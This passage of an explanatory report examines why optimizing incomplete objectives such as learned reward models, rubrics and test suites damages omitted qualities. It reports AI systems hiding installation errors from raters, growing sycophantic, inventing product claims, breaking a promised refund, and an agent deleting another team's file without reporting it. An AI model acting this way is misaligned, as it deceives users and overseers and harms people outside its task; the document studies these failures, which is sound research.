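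Pricing an externality requires an authority that the polluter can't ignore. The EPA recorded 100% compliance among the plants in its sulphur scheme in 2016, and the government could monitor and punish any company that cheated. A charge on what an AI system uses would likewise need someone able to detect the use and enforce the charge, even if the system had a strong incentive to avoid it.

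## Do reward models learned from people avoid the problem?

Learning a reward from people's judgements partly solves the problem, because nobody has to list everything that matters in advance. But the reward still gives no weight to attributes that raters can't perceive, and it may give the wrong weight to those they can.

### How developers train on human judgements

The usual way to learn a reward model from people is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes its three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers. Then people compare answers to the same prompt, and their choices train the reward model. Finally, the language model answers many more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

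The reward model is normally a language model too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made theirs from GPT-3 models by adding an output that gives a single number for the whole response. Training adjusts these scores until they predict the raters' choices. Under the standard rule, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

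1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. An answer that scores one point more than another should win 73% of the time. If raters in fact choose it 90% of the time, training widens the gap to about 2.2 points.

In the last stage, developers maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that gave the cost of wrong weights. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the ideal result of this stage, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to

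old probability × e^(β × score)

A larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistaken belief in 20% of its answers, and agreeing always scores half a point more than correcting the user. The share of agreeing answers rises to 29% at β = 1 and to 65% at β = 4.

A simpler alternative is *best-of-n* sampling. The language model writes n answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

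### Why this might work

Suppose the education ministry stopped using exam scores and instead showed parents recordings of two school weeks and asked which they would choose for their child. A parent might reject a week of silent drill without mentioning curiosity. A reward model that scores the whole recording can learn from anything that affects the choice, including values that no official wrote down. It may also learn such values in pretraining, because human writing is full of praise and complaints about how people treat one another.

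*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) restates a theorem that gives conditions under which a reward model learned from people would leave nothing out. If raters see everything that happens and choose by the Bradley–Terry rule according to its true value, unlimited comparisons determine that value up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. In practice, raters don't see everything, they make mistakes, and the data are limited.

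### Consequences that raters don't see

Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all that raters see. Suppose, for illustration, that a failed installation is worth −5 if the log shows the error and −6 if the assistant hides it, and that not attempting the installation is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a one in ten chance that it hides a failure will score it −0.6. Hiding the error raises the score from −5 to −0.6 but lowers the true value from −5 to −6. The incentive to hide errors disappears only if raters think the chance of a hidden failure is at least five in six.

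Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the assistant produces long logs, even though raters dislike them, because raters would otherwise assume it had done nothing. When observations follow predictably from events, a policy that is best by the learned score but not truly best must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that scores lower.

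A reward model omits differences that raters can't see, because two outcomes that look the same to them get the same score. Developers can partly correct for this if they know what raters believe about the things the raters can't see. In four small simulations, this correction led to the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. But even with unlimited feedback and a perfect account of raters' beliefs, several reward functions may fit every choice the raters make, and some of them can lead to arbitrarily bad policies. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that developers could query a model of those beliefs instead of writing them out in full, which could take extremely large tables.

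People giving feedback can't see consequences that haven't happened yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model, as a shopping assistant. Simulated customers couldn't see the products' features, so they relied on its advice. A customer's true utility was −1 for a purchase that didn't meet their requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but their true utility fell below zero, worse than if they had bought nothing. In one case, the assistant falsely told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it.

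Satisfaction and utility both rose when customers learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the assistant. A larger language model played the customers in the main experiments, but this hindsight also improved both measures in an online study with people.

### Errors that raters miss

Raters may have all the evidence and still lack the time or skill to judge it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to difficult questions and programming problems. RLHF made the model more convincing but no better at either task. People's false positive rate, or how often they accepted wrong answers, rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

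The problem here is mostly misweighting. Raters catch some errors, so the reward model gives accuracy a positive weight, but it gives persuasiveness too much. If no rater could find a particular error in ten minutes, the reward model gives no weight to avoiding it, which is omission rather than misweighting.

### Attributes that the data don't separate

Suppose that in every comparison people choose the answer with more correct points, and each point takes 50 words. If q is the number of correct points and L the number of words, then L = 50q, and three scores predict every choice equally well: q, L/50 and 2q − L/50. Once training changes the answers, the link between points and words can break. A model that maximizes L/50 can then pad its answers, because that score has no term for correctness. The score 2q − L/50 includes correctness but also rewards shorter answers when the number of correct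 points is the same.

So the reward model may omit an attribute, misweight it or do neither, depending on how it handles what the comparisons leave undetermined. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that a larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Developers would need comparisons in which the two attributes vary separately. Pretraining may lead the reward model to the right score anyway, but developers can't confirm that from the comparisons.

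### Wrong weights

Even when raters can judge an attribute and the training data include answers that differ in it, the reward model may give it the wrong weight. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges on pairs of answers in which one had an added feature, such as jargon. The models' rankings differed from the judges' more than 50% of the time for vagueness and jargon, and about 15% of the time for structured formatting.

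Weights can also be wrong because people value a step for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent tries to reach a step with a reward of −1, after which it collects a prize and starts again. If each attempt to reach the step succeeds 10% of the time and the prize has a reward of 11, the best policy averages about 0.83 a turn. Raters sensibly prefer the step to more waiting, because the prize comes next. But the reward function that best fits their choices gives credit to the step itself, and the policy that maximizes this function repeats the step forever, receiving −1 every turn.

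### What stronger optimization does to these errors

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of overoptimization. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimized answers against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

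The gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed

d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is unrelated to the one in the RLHF formula). The peak comes at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance.

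Simple random noise would not explain the fall. If a proxy equals the gold score plus such noise, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never drops. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data, and compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes. But the proxies received the same text as the gold model, so their errors came from how they scored it rather than from missing information. The experiment could not measure the harm from things that people overlook.

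*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. It found that performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that developers allow. Ignoring constants, 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 9. Doubling that takes 100 million comparisons, and performance then improves by only 41%.

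Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization there too.

A reward model can have a tiny average error and still fail badly under optimization, like the spiked objective that almost always matched human ratings. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except for one kind of terrible answer, which it gives the highest score. If the language model writes that kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts, users would see it about 1% of the time with best-of-100 sampling and more than 99% of the time with best-of-50,000.

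Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove more generally that if the reward model's mean squared error is ε², best-of-N sampling can fall short of a good policy by an amount roughly proportional to ε√N, where N is the number of answers sampled. Their remedy limits how far the system favours answers that were originally rare, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, but their method kept its gains.

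*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues against measuring reward models by squared error, because doubling every score changes the error but not which answer wins. It proves that best-of-N is optimal when a reward model is accurate about pairwise win rates. It still treats reward hacking as a problem and proposes a method to reduce it.

### Length

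Reward models can give length the wrong weight. Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can be made longer and stay correct. An older model rewarded verbosity, but state-of-the-art models sometimes overcorrected and penalized it.

Correcting one weight can also make another error more important. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small language model, with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also sounded more confident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Similarly, when Dantzig capped the bran in his diet, the computer prescribed molasses.

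Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, so developers have to examine the answers that result from optimizing the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had worked.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

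*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak optimization, any trait becomes more common in proportion to its covariance with the reward across the starting model's answers. Sycophancy therefore increases if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct the user. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough to increase it.

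To measure how often reward models favour agreeing with a user over correcting them, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. The reward models did reward truth, since corrections scored higher on most questions, but they sometimes gave agreement more weight.

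On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that had a similar problem. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

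The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model. Its written guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, so the company knew it mattered.

OpenAI's explanation is that the combined reward weighted its signals badly. The thumbs signal itself also left out how the advice would work out, because people click before they know. In an earlier post, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes.

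### Written rubrics bring back explicit omission

Many developers now also use *rubrics*, written checklists for grading answers. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. This makes the objective easier to inspect, but a person or a model again has to list what matters.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions with a separate rubric for each one. In the medical experiment with an accurate grader, three leading models compared the trained model with the original. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not.

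The judges also rated particular qualities without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. A rubric can easily list facts to include, but hardly every way an answer could be misleading or bloated.

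A better grader helped with only part of the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak grader in the medical experiment, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the accurate grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%, and overall quality fell less than half as much. But no grader can credit a quality that the rubric doesn't mention. The evidence is limited because the judges were AI models, each experiment ran only once, and the researchers did not change the balance of the rubrics to test whether it had caused the decline.

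Rubrics can misweight even the criteria they list. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to seek emergency care and 1 point for each of six minor details. An answer with all six details and no warning scores 6 out of 11, while one with only the warning scores 5, even though the patient needs the warning whatever else the answer contains. Developers can instead group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

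*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't keep optimizing the same checklist. This may discourage narrow tricks, but it can't reward anything missing from the full list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training, which could fill any gaps the repair process finds.

Rewards based on checking answers omit even more than reward models learned from people. A model is rewarded for writing programs that pass tests or for reaching the right result in mathematics, so readable code and clear explanations count only if they help it do that. The omission matters less when people mainly want a correct answer.

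Here, a constitution is a fixed set of general principles that a model uses to judge answers. A broad principle such as avoiding harm covers far more cases than a checklist, because the judging model fills in the details. Shapira and colleagues suggest that explicit rules could avoid copying raters' preference for agreement. But the reward then depends on what the constitution's writers thought to include and how the judging model interprets it. This dependence follows from how the method works, though experiments have tested it less directly than they have tested rubrics.

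### How much does a small weight protect?

A reward model learned from people often gives a small weight to an attribute that a handwritten objective would have left out. How much this helps depends on how valuable the first small amount of the attribute is.

Suppose the head teacher with 20 hours a week maximizes a learned reward instead of test scores. The reward weights tested hours correctly but gives untested hours only a fraction of their true weight. The table shows how many untested hours remain under two kinds of diminishing returns.

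| Learned weight, as a share of the true weight | Untested hours if value is √hours | Untested hours if value is log(1 + hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

Any positive weight preserves some discussion when value is measured with square roots, as in Wang and Huang's example. With the logarithm, the first minute of discussion has only limited value, so a weight below about 5% preserves none.

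Even where some of the attribute survives, the loss can be large. In the square-root case, a weight of 10% avoids less than a quarter of the loss that complete omission would cause. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also helps, because it can stop training long before the school reaches these end points. But this works only if the starting model behaves well and developers keep the penalty strong enough.

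None of this helps with consequences that raters never perceive. They still have zero weight in the learned reward, so the original argument applies to them in full. Lang and colleagues expect such consequences to become more common as assistants do more work that users don't see.

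## Have omitted qualities got worse in real systems?

Qualities that an objective leaves out have got worse in several real systems, but most of the measured losses are modest, and researchers have sometimes looked for a loss and found none. If the argument is right, an omitted quality should also fall further as the optimizer gets stronger. Researchers have rarely tested this, because most of them compare an optimizer with no optimizer instead of a strong one with a weak one.

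### What would count as evidence

Suppose an inspector suspects that the exam target has made a school's pupils less curious. Low curiosity alone would prove little, because the pupils may have been no more curious before the ministry set the target. The inspector needs a measure of curiosity that doesn't rely on exam scores, and a baseline, such as a similar school without the target. The case is much stronger if curiosity is lowest in the schools that pursue scores hardest.

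The inspector should also distinguish a trade-off from neglect. In a trade-off, the head teacher moves hours from discussion to drill, so raising scores lowers curiosity. The argument about incomplete objectives concerns trade-offs. Under neglect, the head teacher spends any new money on drill and leaves discussion as it was. Suppose exam performance rises from 40 to 80 on a 100-point scale while curiosity rises from 20 to 30. The gap grows from 20 points to 50 even though the pupils have become more curious.

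One way to tell the two apart is to ask for the missing quality and see whether anything else gets worse. If the head teacher can add discussion without lowering scores, the school was only neglecting discussion.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

The recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model raised revenue and engagement at the expense of content diversity and community well-being. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured something close to this on Twitter (now X). Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for two minutes.

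In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. As a baseline, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, in random order. The table gives the effect of engagement ranking in standard deviations of the chronological baseline.

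| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

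Readers reported feeling more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three to fall, because platforms keep the algorithms that bring people back.

These results are close to what the argument requires. Twitter had already found in its own randomized experiments that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so the proxy rose, while readers' opinion of the political tweets they saw fell. Raising one can lower the other because a timeline has few places near the top, and an angry tweet there displaces something else. But the losses are fractions of a standard deviation, and readers liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall.

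The comparison may understate the effect, because the algorithm had already influenced which accounts people followed, and people who write tweets may have learned what it promotes. Both would make the chronological baseline more like the ranked feed.

Milli and colleagues also tried a different objective. They reordered each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user had said they wanted to see such tweets, then kept the top ten. These were less angry, partisan and hostile than the ten ranked by engagement. But the new objective also left out contact with the other side. Almost all the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the opponents stayed about as common.

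A small change largely fixed this. Users could answer only yes, indifferent or no, so many tweets had the same score. When the researchers broke these ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and users saw no more content from their own side than in the other feeds. The change did not lower the feed's score on the objective, because tied tweets were equally good by the users' own ratings. The earlier example in which x and z had separate budgets worked the same way.

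### Do the effects last?

People can feel worse about their opponents just after reading a tweet without becoming more polarized. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper states that engagement metrics contribute to polarization online, but longer trials offer little support for this claim. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content, but their polarization did not change significantly. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which the ranking algorithms had been limiting.

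A trial like this changes the feeds of a small share of users. Everyone else's feed still rewards engagement, so people who write posts still have the same reasons to be provocative. Milli and colleagues point out that the trial would therefore not detect any harm that ranking does by changing what people write.

Piccardi and colleagues found a small effect on attitudes in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). During the 2024 US presidential campaign, they used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. Raising or lowering the amount of hostile political content changed how people felt about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The study didn't vary the strength of engagement ranking, but its result makes it more plausible that the extra hostility from Twitter's engagement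 ranking did some harm.

Facebook had already tried to repair its objective. In January 2018, it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments among friends, over passive viewing. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal memos in which Facebook's researchers warned that the new weights rewarded outrage, because angry posts attract comments and reshares. If the researchers were right, Facebook had added a badly weighted proxy for the quality it had left out. The memos are weaker evidence than a published experiment, since outsiders can't check most of the data behind them.

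Some of the harm people attribute to ranking may come from users' own choices. Milli and colleagues summarize studies that found viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions or links on other sites, although many observers had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step.

### Code that passes its tests

Developers often train and judge coding agents by automatic tests, which don't check whether other programmers can read, maintain and extend the code.

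METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, tested Anthropic's early-2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). Each task had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to be added to the project as it stood. Even the attempts that passed every test needed about 26 more minutes of human work on average.

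| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

If the model had passed tests by skimping on documentation, the successful attempts should have had worse documentation than the failed ones. Faults were about as common in both, which looks like neglect, though four successes are too few to settle the matter.

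METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger follow-up. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68% to allow for how much maintainers' judgements vary. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below their score on the automatic tests.

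Newer models generally did better on both measures. Acceptance seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this estimate is uncertain, and it falls to about 4 points for models that were the best available when they came out. METR found that the main improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, was in code quality, which the tests ignored. Anthropic may have rewarded code quality in training, in which case the training objective did not omit it.

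METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also expects better instructions would fix many of the faults.

### Code that agents keep extending

Code quality declined when agents had to build on their own work. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each in three to eight stages. At each stage, an agent received new requirements and the code it had written so far, and hidden tests checked whether the result worked.

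Orlanski and colleagues also measured two qualities that the tests ignored. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity has accumulated in a few tangled functions. Each function has a mass of

complexity × √(number of lines)

where complexity counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160, and so do the ten small ones together, so erosion is 50%.

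Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects and found it twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. The projects also deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts as people extended them.

Every agent got the same simple instruction to solve the problem, and none saw the tests, so the decline came from repeatedly extending the code rather than from pursuing a score harder. GPT-5.5 passed the most stages and also wrote the least eroded and least verbose code, so test results and code quality did not have to conflict.

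Orlanski and colleagues also tried asking for the missing quality. Instructions to write clean code reduced initial verbosity by up to about a third. The trade-off was mild: the cost of each stage rose by 12% on average, and correctness fell by 2.3 percentage points. The instructions did not slow the decline from stage to stage.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on a proxy and measured qualities it left out. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages about the same subject, and 20 simulated readers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

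Only popularity determined the winner, so the training objective omitted truth, although El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful. One product description, for a watch case, did not mention the case's material. The original model's pitch did not mention it either, but after training, the pitch described soft, flexible silicone.

GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. The table shows the results of the training that used readers' comments. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model was as popular as the original.

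| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. The largest change was in disinformation, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. El and Zou's abstract reports this as a 188.6% increase, which sounds more dramatic. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different versions of the training.

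Two cases do not look like a trade-off. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40% more likely to mislead but won hardly any extra customers. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and less often false. Some of the change may be a side effect of training on the model's own messages, regardless of which ones readers prefer. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much.

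The readers and the judge were both AI models, but El and Zou checked part of the result with people. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the simulated win rate, so the simulated readers were a good guide to real readers' preferences, at least for sales.

### Agents with money to make or goals to balance

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, reported a clearer trade-off in February 2026. It gave models a simulated vending-machine business and told them to do whatever it took to maximize their bank balance after a year. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it because every dollar counted. Paying would have lowered the balance, so honesty conflicted directly with the objective. But the instruction came close to telling the model to ignore everything else,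 and a few incidents aren't enough to estimate how often models behave this way under ordinary instructions.

Even stating every goal may not be enough. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave two small, older models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, simple tasks that lasted 100 steps. In one task, the model had to keep two quantities close to a target of 100. GPT-4o mini often did this well at first, then consumed more and more of one quantity. In one run, that quantity finished 10,978 above its target.

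In another task, more of each quantity was always better, but with diminishing returns, so the best plan was to balance the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run by splitting ten units a step fairly evenly. From the eleventh step, it put all ten into the first quantity, and it finished with 1,076 of the first and 154 of the second. If each quantity were worth its square root, this total would be worth about 9% less than an even split. A hint to balance the quantities improved the results, but the models still sometimes failed.

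These tasks omitted nothing from the objective, so they can't test the argument directly. The failures may not come from optimization. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest one possible explanation: a model copies the pattern of its own recent actions, which could lead it to a corner solution that no objective rewards. They chose their published examples to illustrate the failures and did not calculate how often they occurred. Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to keep near a target.

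### Does a stronger optimizer do more damage?

The best-known early example of an AI system ignoring the purpose of its task comes from the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play it, using the game's score as the reward. Players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

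*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites a long list of similar failures. In one, a program that had to sort a list returned an empty one, which counted as sorted. People collected these cases because they were surprising, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are.

Pan and colleagues (2022) ran one of the few experiments that varied an optimizer's strength. They trained weaker and stronger agents on flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and other settings. Stronger agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. When the reward was the average speed of traffic, agents with larger networks learned to stop a car from joining a motorway so that the cars already on it could keep moving fast. In some cases, true reward dropped suddenly once agents passed a certain strength,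 and tests on weaker agents would not have predicted the drop.

The evidence from deployed systems doesn't cover a range of optimization strengths. Milli and colleagues compared ranking with no ranking, and El and Zou compared models before and after training. METR compared models of different ages, but these differed in many ways besides strength. In experiments on reward models, researchers did increase optimization step by step, and the answers became more flattering or longer. The longest record comes from dairy breeding, where fertility fell for decades as breeders selected for milk.

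A better test would be to train copies of one model on the same proxy for different lengths of time, then have people rate qualities that the proxy ignores. The researchers would need to choose those qualities in advance, because anyone can find something that got worse if they have enough measures to choose from. Milli and colleagues chose their main outcomes in advance.

### Differences between models

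Capability alone does not determine how badly a model behaves. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

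Cheating in these tests includes both tampering with the scoring and sacrificing things that the task did not mention. Faisal describes a clear example of the second, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Deleting the file helped the agent meet its objective, which measured only storage space.

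GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available, yet it cheated least, so the way developers train a model must matter a great deal. This result is consistent with the argument, which applies only to what an objective omits. Developers know about cheating and can penalize it in training, and once they do, the objective no longer omits honest work. A low rate of cheating is therefore weak evidence of how the same model treats qualities its developers have not thought to test.

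Measured rates can also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to review the reasoning and actions of AI systems during its own tests and flag cheating. AISI describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model may have missed some cases.

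## Can an optimizer be told to leave everything else alone?

Developers can penalize an optimizer for changing things outside its task, and in small simulated worlds such penalties have prevented much of the damage. But developers still have to decide what counts as a change and how heavily to penalize each one, which brings back part of the problem of listing everything people value.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, observed that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". Their example is a robot that breaks a vase while carrying boxes. A designer who foresees this can penalize breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every *side effect*. They therefore suggested penalizing the robot for changing the environment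 in general, or limiting how much it may change. Like Neth, they assume that the world already suits people fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good.

### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an ideal case in which the optimizer can't change the omitted attributes at all. Let p be the attributes in the proxy, q the omitted ones, and q₀ the starting values of q. The proxy is true utility with the omitted attributes frozen:

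proxy(p) = U(p, q₀)

Their Proposition 2 states that the proxy equals true utility in every state where q is still q₀. Among these states, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility, so overoptimization can't happen.

The proof only substitutes q₀ for q, so the result is true almost by definition. Holding the omitted attributes fixed rules out the transfers that the exchange argument depends on. The result also assumes that the proxy weights the included attributes correctly. If the recommender that started at (3, 3, 6, 6) held diversity and well-being at 6, but its proxy gave engagement quality a tenth of its true weight, true utility would still fall from 18 to about 17.8.

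With the right weights, revenue and quality rise to about 3.7 each and utility reaches 19.5, close to the best possible value of 20. The school gains nothing, because its timetable is full. If the 16 untested hours can't change, the head teacher can't add any tested hours, so the school never reaches the better split of ten and ten. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this problem by also letting people change which attributes are fixed as the work proceeds.

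The difficulty is now to tell the optimizer what to hold fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Other researchers have looked for a way to measure change without listing the attributes.

### Changed compared with what?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the objective as

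task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

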